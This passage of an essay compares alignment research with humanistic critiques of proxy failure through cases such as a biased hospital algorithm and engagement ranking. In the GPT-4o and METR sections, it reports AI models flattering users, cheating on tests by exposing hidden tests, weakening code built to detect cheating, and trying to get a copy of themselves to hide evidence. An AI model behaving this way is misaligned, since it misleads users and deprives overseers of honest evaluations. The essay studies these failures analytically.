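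Tuomas Pernu asks whose wishes determine whether something has failed. An addict's drug use is a failure by the standard of her long-term plans, but her dopamine system is working as it should. The biologist Peter Nonacs makes a similar point about peahens. A hen that picks the male with the showiest tail may have less healthy chicks, but if her goal is many grandchildren, she has chosen well, because her sons will inherit the tail and attract mates.

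John and colleagues answer that a proxy fails only relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no single choice is correct. This is consistent, but it means their thesis can't settle the target test. In their table of examples, the goal of ranking content on social media is "e.g., entertainment". If the goal is advertising revenue instead, the failure may disappear. In their reply, they suggest that profit should arguably give way to the goals of individual people. Many readers will agree, but that is a moral judgement that doesn't follow from the theory.

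Another objection is that the fault often lies with the goal rather than the proxy. On this view, counting rats could never have succeeded because the officials were trying to recreate France in a tropical city. John and colleagues agree that some goals deserve to be abandoned. They also concede that proxies in social life very often help to maintain a power structure by making people believe that the structure serves a worthy aim. Such a proxy works for the people in power, so this concession brings John and colleagues close to the critical theorists.

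Their thesis therefore makes a good case that failures in very different systems can share a structure. The details of each case determine whether the failure has that structure and by whose standard it is a failure.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give their sickest patients extra nursing and easier appointments. They choose these patients using software that scores everyone for risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied one widely used product at a large teaching hospital. The software automatically put forward for the programme anyone above the 97th percentile of risk. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their later costs and health.

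The software's developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But among patients at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. If the software had treated equally sick patients equally, 46.5 per cent of the patients it put forward would have been Black, rather than 17.7 per cent.

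The true target was the need for care, and the proxy was cost. In Neth's terms, cost is a *correlated* proxy because it is not itself part of need.

The case lacks the pressure that the structure test requires. Nobody gamed the score, and the study does not show that cost became a worse guide to need because hospitals used it. Black patients were already receiving less care, and the training data recorded that. One of the best-known proxy failures in machine learning is therefore an open failure, which John and colleagues' original thesis does not cover.

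In the technical account, the mistake is the choice of what to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

That account does not explain why the errors fell mainly on Black patients. The critics explain this better. Medical bills, like the company accounts that Weber discussed, record what people obtained, not what they needed. Obermeyer and colleagues name poorer access to care and many Black patients' distrust of the health system among the causes of the gap.

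The critics can also explain why cost seemed natural to predict. Insurers already recorded it in a standard form, whereas someone would have had to decide how to measure need. In another commentary on John and colleagues, Higgins and other psychologists call this kind of selection *proxy pruning*, in which people keep the evidence that is easiest to read and gradually drop the rest.

But another of the findings weakens the case a critic might make for relying on doctors' judgement instead. Doctors at this hospital could enrol patients whom the software had not put forward automatically, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than a different label would have.

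The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84 per cent. New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the software, to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it did not discriminate.

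Predicting cost would make sense for an insurer that ran such a programme only to save money. The insurer would want to find the most expensive patients, and by that standard the software worked.

### A feed that ranks posts by engagement

Social media companies commonly rank posts by how likely each user is to respond to them. When Twitter published parts of its ranking code in spring 2023, a predicted "like" added 0.5 to a post's score, a predicted reply added 13.5, and a reply that the post's author would respond to added 75. The code did not distinguish angry replies from grateful ones, but it subtracted 74 if the user seemed likely to block the author or ask to see less.

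In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with a list of the newest posts from accounts a user follows. In February 2023 they collected posts from both versions of the feed for 806 users, then asked the users what each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

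Sixty-two per cent of the political posts that the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. The algorithm's selection also left users feeling worse about that side. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall, but not its political posts.

Robertson and three other psychologists (2024) offer an explanation in their commentary on John and colleagues. People evolved to notice threats, so attention works as a rough proxy for what matters to their safety. Social media companies use attention as a proxy for what people want to see. A hostile post can score high on both proxies without being a real threat or something the reader would choose to see.

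If the true target is what users say they want, the technical account fits reasonably well. Engagement is an imperfect proxy, the ranking system optimises strongly for it, and users get political posts they don't prefer. But the audit compared two feeds at one moment, so it could not test whether the gap was growing. Robertson and her colleagues think it may grow, because the ranking encourages people to write whatever captures attention.

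A company that makes its money from advertising may have a different target. It wants people to keep using the service, and engagement could be a good proxy for that. Robertson and her colleagues cite evidence that people use social media less when they see less toxic content. They also cite reports that Meta considered demoting posts that were "bad for the world" but decided against it because users spent less time on its platforms. If the company is the principal, the system may be doing what the company wants.

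The critics' account explains more in this case because the main question is whose goal the system should serve. Horkheimer's charge that nobody examines such goals applies directly. An alignment researcher can represent the conflict by giving the user and the company different utility functions, but the formal models don't determine which function the system ought to serve.

It is still uncertain whether optimising for engagement serves the company. Hostile feeds might drive away users or advertisers over several years, which would make this month's engagement a poor proxy even for revenue. Milli and colleagues did not measure revenue, so their audit does not show whether this happens.

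The chronological feed, however, is a problem for critics who blame the algorithm for most of the hostility. Just over half of its political posts were angry too, and they came from accounts that users had chosen to follow. Ranking raised that share by ten percentage points. A general complaint about instrumental reason would not have revealed how much of the anger came from ranking.

Users' stated preferences are also a doubtful target. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by these preferences, hostile posts became less common, but users may have seen more posts they agreed with. People would disagree about whether that made the feed better or just more comfortable.

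### A chatbot that learned from approval

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people then used each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update. OpenAI (2025) explained what happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. *Sycophancy* is the usual term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

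The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

The true target was help that serves the user over time, and approval was a proxy for it. Users rate an answer soon after reading it, usually before acting on it, so advice that pleases them but turns out badly may still earn a thumbs-up. According to Neth, a proxy can include everything that matters and still fail by weighting the parts wrongly. OpenAI's explanation partly fits this description, because the trouble came from adding a fairly informative signal to others, which upset the balance between them.

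The technical account explains the behaviour well. Training pushed the model towards responses that won approval, and it became obvious that these weren't always helpful. OpenAI and many of its users agreed that the result was bad. But the diagnosis is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company published no measurements of how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't check it.

The decision to release the update needs a different explanation. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's manner seemed slightly off. The company's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy. The managers trusted the figures over the impressions of a few testers, a choice OpenAI now calls wrong.

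A specification error in the reward explains the flattery, but not why the company discounted its own testers' warnings. Porter's explanation of why large organisations rely on numbers fits that decision. The trial made matters worse because it relied on users' approval, as the new reward did, so a model that had learned to win approval would pass.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model. Those participants became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. This resembles value capture, because the flattery also affects the judgement people would use to notice it. The experiments were short, though, and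 did not show that anyone's values changed permanently.

Critics of metrics could easily overstate what this case shows. OpenAI's users noticed the flattery, mocked it in public and got it withdrawn within days. Most of them clearly had a standard for good advice that did not depend on the button.

### An agent that games its tests

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR could not measure its abilities reliably (METR 2026).

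METR gives a model software tasks and estimates its *time horizon*, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task rules out. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up.

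| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the top of the widest interval is more than five years of full-time work. Each way of handling a cheat has a flaw. Counting it as a failure ignores the chance that the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with engineering skill when it showed skill at finding leaks. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a capable model.

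Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. GPT-5.6 Sol's standing also depends on the method chosen. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that on the usual count it roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. METR considers none of its three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

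For each task, the true target was a working solution that followed the rules, and the proxy was passing the hidden tests. The technical account explains the cheating well, because a system that has learned to pass tests has learned to do whatever passes them. But METR did not trace the behaviour to a particular reward in training, and it thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

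Another commentary on John and colleagues helps explain why such cheating is hard to prevent. Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, argues that people hire an agent because she knows more about the task than they do, so she can nearly always find a way to satisfy their assessment. He imagines a saleswoman who earns 10 per cent commission on her first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15 per cent on the second million and 20 per cent on the rest. If she sells $4 million evenly over the year, she earns $400,000. If she books it all in one quarter, she earns $650,000. Her employer can close that loophole, but she will probably find another before her employer does.

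Humanistic critics tend to attribute gaming to what people stand to gain or lose, as with Campbell's police officers, who had careers to protect. GPT-5.6 Sol had no job at stake, so a habit formed in training seems to be enough to produce gaming in this case. A theory based only on careers, funding or fear of the auditor would not have predicted that.

The critics explain more about the time horizon, which is a proxy for what the model can do in general. METR has to decide what counts as doing a task before it can measure how well a model does tasks, and here that decision changed the result from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks. Scholars in STS have long argued that measurements contain decisions of this kind. Readers can forget that anyone made the decision because it usually has little effect on the number.

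The terms of the evaluation support another of their themes. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before METR published it. METR says the review concerned confidential material and did not lead it to change any conclusions, but it still warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR finds the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. If later models seemed to cheat much less, METR might worry more, since those models might only have learned to hide it. In the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The rate of detected cheating is therefore a proxy too, and developers who train models to lower it could make it useless.

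A laboratory study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), suggests that learning to cheat on tests can change a model's other behaviour. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to weaken the code in 12 per cent of cases.

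When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. The reward was the same whether or not the model was told this, so the difference must come from what it had learned to associate with cheating. This unexpectedly parallels Power's idea of colonisation, in which an auditor's standards spread into the work itself. The parallel is partial because the researchers set up the temptation on purpose, and a model's associations are not the same as an institution's values.

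### How the choice of case decides the answer

The table applies the structure and target tests to all four cases.

| Case | Proxy and true target | Structure: does pressure separate them? | Target: does it exist apart from the measuring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | Cost, for need | Not shown; the gap was already in the data | Yes, though medical records show it imperfectly |
| Engagement ranking | Engagement, for what users want | Yes for users, though the audit did not test whether the gap grows; perhaps not for the company | Disputed, because users and the company have different goals and the feed may shape what users want |
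| GPT-4o update | Approval, for lasting help | Yes | Mostly, though flattery can affect users' judgement |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Passing the tests, for doing the task | Yes | Yes for a single task, but the time horizon depends on what METR counts as success |

The GPT-4o update alone could support a strong case that both accounts describe the same problem. It involved a proxy, pressure to optimise it, and a target that nearly everyone recognised. On this reading, the critics' remarks about trust in numbers would seem to add useful detail to an explanation based on a badly chosen reward.

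The feed would support the opposite conclusion. Correcting its specification helps little until someone decides whose wishes it should express, and calling the problem "misspecification" can seem to play down a conflict of interest. A writer who used only the hospital algorithm might conclude that optimisation has little to do with the problem, because the harm came from unequal treatment that the software copied. One who used only the GPT-5.6 Sol case might conclude that the problem is mostly cheating.

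John and colleagues also begin with a favourable case. The goal in Hanoi was simply to have fewer rats, so readers see at once that the bounty failed. Their table of examples includes good education and scientific progress, but people who agree that the bounty failed could still disagree about whether a school has failed.

Their table lists only failures, so it can't show how often proxies go wrong, and neither can the four cases here. Many hospitals, websites and laboratories use imperfect measures that work well enough, but people rarely write reports about them.

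Public cases also leave out failures that nobody could see. Researchers could compare the hospital's scores with patients' illnesses, and ChatGPT's users could compare flattery with good advice. But the law school applicants who came to want a high rank for its own sake had nothing to compare the rank with.

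## Who or what is held responsible

In all four cases somebody chose the proxy, but that person may not be the one to blame. The responsibility test concerns whose act, or which arrangement, produced the gap between the objective and the true target. People have blamed the designers, the firm that employs them and the economy it competes in, and some writers think nobody is at fault.

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean having caused a harm, deserving blame for it or having a duty to put it right. If a pipe bursts in a freak frost and floods the flat below, the owner upstairs may have done nothing wrong but still have to pay for the repairs. Two writers can therefore hold different parties responsible without disagreeing.

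### The designers who wrote the objective

The racing boat circled for bonuses because OpenAI had rewarded it for points earned in the game. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), a computer scientist and a scholar of law and economics, write in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the company didn't anticipate that circling would score so well. They accept that misalignment is sometimes a plain design error, just as a contract is sometimes badly drafted.

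The best argument for blaming designers is that they have the most control. They choose what the system pursues, see the results first and can change the objective, while the people the system scores can do none of this. Changing the objective can also make a large difference, as it did when researchers replaced cost with illness in the hospital algorithm. Blaming society for such an error would excuse the people who could most easily have avoided it.

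How much blame designers deserve depends on what they could have known. The first designer to reward a boat for points had little reason to expect it to circle. Anyone who makes the same choice now has less excuse, because the case has been public since 2016.

Designers also seldom choose the task. An engineer whose manager tells her to increase the time people spend on an app can't decide to maximise their well-being instead. In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, the philosopher Daniela Tafani objects that talk of value alignment treats harms as separate biases for engineers to correct. She would rather people refused automated statistical decisions altogether. If she is right, the serious mistake was the decision to build the system, and the engineer who chose the label may have had no part in it.

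### Why nobody can write a complete objective

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the more interesting failures are not errors. They compare a designer to an employer. Ideally, the employer would offer a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what the worker will receive for every action in every possible circumstance. Such a contract would align the worker's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims, but people can hardly ever write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

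Economists and lawyers have studied why contracts have gaps, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel in reward design for each main reason.

| Why a contract has gaps | The parallel in reward design |
|---|---|
| People cannot think of every circumstance | Designers do not foresee side effects |
| Working out and drafting more terms is costly | Designers limit the effort they spend on the reward |
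| A court could not observe or verify some matters | No known technique can teach the system some aims |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | Designers expect to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to fill the gap in a dispute | Designers expect a third party to complete the reward |
| One side keeps information back to gain an advantage | Designers hide information from the system so that it learns better, or an advanced system tries to preserve its original reward |

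They conclude that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Some gaps in what is rewarded are even sensible. If a school paid teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers might neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a fixed salary can be better in such cases.

Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her way. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot with the same reward will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the robot acts differently because it lacks access to the rules and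 customs that complete the worker's contract. They don't think designers could simply add the missing norm, since the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, nobody may care about the vase, unless it is sacred to the patients.

This is a good argument against treating every gap as somebody's mistake, but it is weaker as a general excuse, because some reasons in the table involve a choice. If a company skips a month of testing to save money and leaves its users to bear the harm, the saving explains the gap but does not justify it. The company also can't excuse the gap by saying that such gaps are predictable. Just as a builder who knows that some timber has hidden flaws should use thicker beams, a developer who knows that a reward is incomplete should watch for what it left out.

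The comparison with contracts also draws attention to the principal and the agent, when the people harmed may be neither. If two airlines agreed to fix their fares in a contract with no gaps, it would serve both airlines perfectly at their passengers' expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do count everyone affected by a system among the people whose values matter. They add that no coherent measure of social welfare can rest only on what individuals say is good for themselves. Society has to make collective judgements about which values to pursue, and these will always conflict with somebody's values.

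One of their suggestions shows how easy this conflict is to overlook. They propose giving Facebook's ranking algorithm a broader reward, based on the values that "Facebook users, advertisers, and others–and hence Facebook–care about". By writing "hence", they assume that what is good for users is also good for the company.

### When the objective suits the firm

If that assumption is false, an objective can serve the firm well and the public badly, as engagement ranking may do. This would be a conflict of interest, not a misspecification. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* makes the related complaint that "intent alignment", the aim of getting a system to do what its operator intends, assumes the intent is known, clear and uncontested. The article also raises the concern that financial incentives often turn alignment work into product development.

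The sociologist Mike Zajko (2025), in *Autocompleting inequality*, applies this argument to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable chatbot. He studied what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published about this process, including instructions to the workers who rate answers. The companies describe their aim as safety or alignment with human values, but Zajko argues that they mainly want a product they can sell. Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users got it to produce racist and sexist messages, and he thinks companies have since tuned their models largely to avoid a similar scandal.

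His most striking evidence concerns portraits of veterinarians made by OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. In the examples OpenAI published in 2023, the veterinarians were consistently white before an adjustment for bias and varied more in age and race after it. When Zajko requested the same portrait 40 times in August 2024, the results resembled those from before the adjustment. Google had meanwhile faced an outcry because its Gemini generator added racial diversity to pictures of Nazis, and it stopped Gemini from producing pictures of people for half of 2024. Zajko concludes that OpenAI chose not to apply its adjustment as announced, but leaves open whether it did so to avoid a similar outcry.

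Commercial interest could explain why a company adds diversity or removes it, since either can prevent a scandal. Because it fits both outcomes, we need separate evidence of motive, and published documents contain little of it. Commercial interest also led companies to curb openly racist answers, where they and the public wanted much the same thing, and Zajko finds this somewhat reassuring.

Their interests may differ more where the harm is hard to see. Zajko cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models trained on human feedback avoided open racism about African Americans but still judged speakers of African-American English more harshly. He also observes that companies focus mostly on race and gender and typically ignore economic class.

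The way companies collect human feedback makes it difficult to say who chose a model's values. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, quote Anthropic researchers who mostly let their paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. An earlier paper had left whoever deploys an AI responsible for how they define alignment. But raters want to keep their jobs, so they have a reason to choose answers they think their employers would like. Zajko describes Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada's study of data work, in which managers at one outsourcing firm constantly urged workers to consider what the client might want.

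The researchers can therefore point to the raters, and the raters to the client. The client can say that it only collected human preferences. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues call the result *ethical opacity*, because users seldom learn who supplied the preferences or by what criteria. The opacity is not total. OpenAI published its 16 pages of instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and admitted that both the instructions and being paid had influenced its raters' preferences. Zajko says the leading companies have become more secretive since then.

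Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that value alignment is impossible as a purely technical task. Values differ between communities, people keep renegotiating them, and no set of training data can cover every situation. These are reasons to doubt that any firm could write a complete objective, however good its motives, so they support Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's argument at least as much as they support blaming the firm.

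Other critics object to the idea of alignment itself. In *Desired behaviors*, Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025) distinguish between "is" norms, the statistical patterns a language model has learned from its data, and "ought" norms, the values developers add to steer it away from undesired behaviour. They find that alignment is mainly about control, and argue that this weakens people's ability to make fuller ethical judgements and political decisions about how to live with AI. For instance, a bank might want its chatbot never to explain how to close an account. If the chatbot complies, its behaviour is "desired", but that word doesn't specify who desires it or whether they should get it.

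Hristova, Magee and Soldatic (2024) argue in *The problem of alignment* that alignment imposes a norm on language. They gave ChatGPT the opening of James Joyce's novel *Ulysses* and asked it to "redact" the passage according to its own rules, then repeated the request on each new version. Buck Mulligan became "Person A", then "Entity A", and the final version kept almost nothing particular about the people, objects or actions. Hristova and colleagues see this as a sign of how these systems treat unusual language. But "redact" commonly means removing sensitive details, and ChatGPT gave that as its reason for cutting the names. The researchers deliberately left the word undefined and did not try the same request on a model without fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show that alignment caused the result.

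Competition may bring a company's interests closer to the public's, because users it treats badly can leave for a rival, but this does not protect everyone the company affects. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a theorem that partly supports the case for competition. If markets are complete and perfectly competitive, voluntary trade leads to a state in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. But they add that people who start with little have little weight in that outcome, as in Weber's example of the grain. Real markets are also incomplete. For example, a person whom others learn to hate through a feed may not use it herself, in which case she cannot leave it for a rival.

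### Corporations as runaway optimisers

A firm might answer that competition leaves it no choice. If so, the fault lies with the economic order, which two science-fiction writers have described in terms borrowed from worries about AI.

In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Ted Chiang discusses Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thinks this resembles how technology companies already pursue growth. In his view, both the AI and the companies lack *insight*, the ability to step back and ask whether their course is a good one. A company's employees have insight, but he believes capitalism discourages them from using it by letting the market decide what counts as good. Charles Stross made a similar comparison that year in a talk in Leipzig. He called corporations slow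 AIs that have existed for a long time, and said they pursue profit much as the machine in a well-known thought experiment pursues paperclips.

The comparison helps explain why replacing the people in charge may change little. An executive who gives up a profitable but harmful feed may lose her job, or lose users to a less scrupulous rival. Everyone in the company could privately regret what it does. This resembles Horkheimer's criticism of instrumental reason, but adds a mechanism, since firms that stop to examine their ends may not survive.

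Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also call Google an artificial agent, but they describe how it can respond to values other than profit. When Google's software labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas, the company had reason to care because its employees and shareholders have ethical views, and because the offence could drive away customers and advertisers. A court can fine a company, and people inside it can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, whereas the strawberry-picking AI in Musk's example has no people inside it who could do so.

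Blaming the whole order can also leave no one responsible, because "the market" can't pay damages or change a law as shareholders and legislators can. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) reports Hadfield's suggestion that the principal–agent problem underlies everything from employment to democracy. If voters are the principals and governments their agents, weak regulation is another incomplete contract, which again raises the question of who should have noticed the gap.

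### Alignment writers who look past the designer

Alignment researchers and humanistic critics do not divide neatly into those who blame the designer and those who blame the social order. In the first half of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, blames societies' pursuit of what is easy to measure. For example, it is easier to persuade someone than to help her find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this difference because it is so good at optimising whatever people can measure.

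He thinks people will at first notice the failures and improve the measures, but the systems will eventually become too complicated for human reasoning to correct. Companies will still make profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and a country that slows down will fall behind its rivals. This story, much of which would fit in Campbell's or Stross's writing, doesn't require any designer to make an unusual mistake or any firm to be especially greedy.

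*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that there is a historical precedent for a user who stopped relying on a powerful new optimiser for a task because its results were absurd, though it doesn't claim that this objection is decisive. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently solves a large class of optimisation problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, after taking great care over the data, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the computer recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

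But anyone can see that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake, and Dantzig lost nothing by ignoring the computer. A city, by contrast, may think its policy is working because reported crime is falling, and a company that gives up a profitable measure may lose business to others that keep it. The precedent is reassuring about failures that people can see and correct without serious loss, such as ChatGPT's flattery. It is much less informative about the failures that Christiano fears most.

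The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also looks beyond the designer, though in another way, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. He examines the argument, which he associates with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that human value is *fragile*, meaning that a machine that optimises hard enough for a slightly wrong goal will produce a world with almost nothing of value in it. The argument relies on what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal effects, in which two goals that agree in ordinary conditions may diverge at the extremes.

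Carlsmith asks why this wouldn't apply between people as well. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday choices, but if each could rearrange the universe, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might leave it empty. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient empirical claim that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough.

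He thinks many humans would do far better with such power than a machine that wants only paperclips, but he argues that we have never had to find out whether they would. People with different values live together partly because none of them can impose a perfect version of their own. He suggests that the alignment problem begins to look less about values and more about the balance of power. On this view, even a well-meaning principal with an accurate objective could be dangerous, and some of the blame belongs to whoever removed the checks on that principal's power.

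Carlsmith acknowledges that a balance of power is not enough by itself, since people will fare badly if everyone powerful is indifferent to them. One reader warns against overstating the danger from people with different values. Population growth also adds such people and reduces each existing person's share of power, yet he doubts that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The danger from newcomers must therefore depend on how powerful they are and whether they cooperate, as well as on their values.

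### Telling an error from a conflict of interest

A designer's error and a principal's self-interest can each produce a system that treats people badly, and either can occur without the other. For example, a charity that wants only to help people in debt might run a chatbot for them and reward it when users report feeling calmer. The chatbot could then learn to reassure people who urgently need to answer a letter from a court, which benefits nobody. A benevolent principal can still misspecify the objective, because good intentions don't enable anyone to foresee every circumstance or measure everything that matters.

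A perfect specifier can still serve a bad principal, as with the gambling app. The same would be true of a lender whose system accurately finds people desperate enough to accept ruinous terms. The Gradient warns that aligning a system with a bad actor's intent would be a problem. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* describes alignment as a tool of control, since a company that wants to shape what citizens believe has to control what its models can say. Ball (2026) writes that the field has learned to recognise the unintended harms of its methods, such as marginalising groups missing from the data, but the lender's harm is intended, and better data would make it worse.

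The two accounts therefore name separate faults, which can occur together.

| | The objective matches what the principal wants | The objective does not match it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal wants what is good for the people affected | Neither fault | Misspecification: the charity's chatbot |
| The principal wants something that harms them | Conflict of interest: the lender's system | Both: a lender with a faulty predictor |

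When both are present, one can limit the harm from the other. If the lender's predictor is poor, it will miss many desperate people, who are safer as a result. Correcting the specification would help the lender and hurt those people, but an engineer who saw only the mismatch would count it as progress.

A company's incentives can also let its designers' mistakes go unnoticed. If a bad objective mostly harms users, the company has less reason to fund the work that would reveal it, and its designers may make sincere mistakes that a company with different incentives would have found. A critic who blames the company and an engineer who blames the reward may therefore be describing an earlier and a later cause of the same failure.

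The two charges need different standards, however. We can show that the charity made an error if we know what it wanted, but to show that the lender acts wrongly we need a view about what it owes to other people. Such a view is easy to form about ruinous loans but much harder to form about a feed whose users enjoy some of the quarrels it shows them. A critic who says that a system harms "the public" has to say which people it harms and by what standard, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point about collective judgement applies to the critic too.

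What a principal does after learning about the gap is often the best evidence of whether it came from an error or a conflict of interest. The maker of the hospital software helped correct it, which suggests an error, whereas Meta reportedly turned down a less harmful ranking, which suggests a conflict of interest. Neither response is conclusive. A firm may correct an objective only for fear of a scandal, as Zajko would expect, or keep a bad one because nobody has found anything better.

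## Which remedies follow from each diagnosis

The remedy test is whether a complaint would disappear if someone specified the objective perfectly. Nobody can do that for anything as complicated as good research, but engineers and critics both propose partial remedies. If one side's remedy doesn't address the other side's complaint, the two complaints probably differ. A remedy for misspecification can even make a conflict of interest worse. For example, better data would help a lender that targets desperate borrowers find more of them.

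### Changing the proxy or using several

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy as optimisation goes on. In their example, the true value of a recommendation platform is the sum of its revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can total at most 100. Suppose the platform has 7 units of revenue, 5 each of engagement quality and diversity, and 1 of well-being, for a true value of 18. Cutting revenue to 6.9 would free enough resources to raise well-being to about 1.55. Well-being therefore has the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the change in true value for a given use of resources, and revenue has the lowest. The designers build a new proxy from these two features and hold the other two fixed. Optimising this proxy brings all four features to 5, which gives the highest possible true value, 20.

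The designers would usually have to repeat this many times with different pairs of features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process approaches the best state if their Compactness condition holds.

Neth objects that the designers would need to measure well-being when its turn came, which they left out because they could not measure it. They would have to hold the other features constant at the same time, perhaps without being able to observe them. They would also need to know how much true value depends on each feature in every state. That requires measuring true value itself, and designers who could do all this would have little need for a proxy.

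Neth still thinks people can sometimes avoid proxy failure by replacing a proxy that has stopped working. For example, he thinks sceptics who ask for a different test of intelligence after a machine passes one are often just updating an imperfect proxy, though others accuse them of moving the goalposts.

Designers can also use several proxies at once. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimised cautiously, for example by counting only the lowest score. An answer that exploits one model's mistake then gains nothing unless the other models share it. This approach nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such groups of models reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because the models often make similar mistakes.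 Neth's worry is broader, since even a large set of proxies can miss something nobody knows how to measure.

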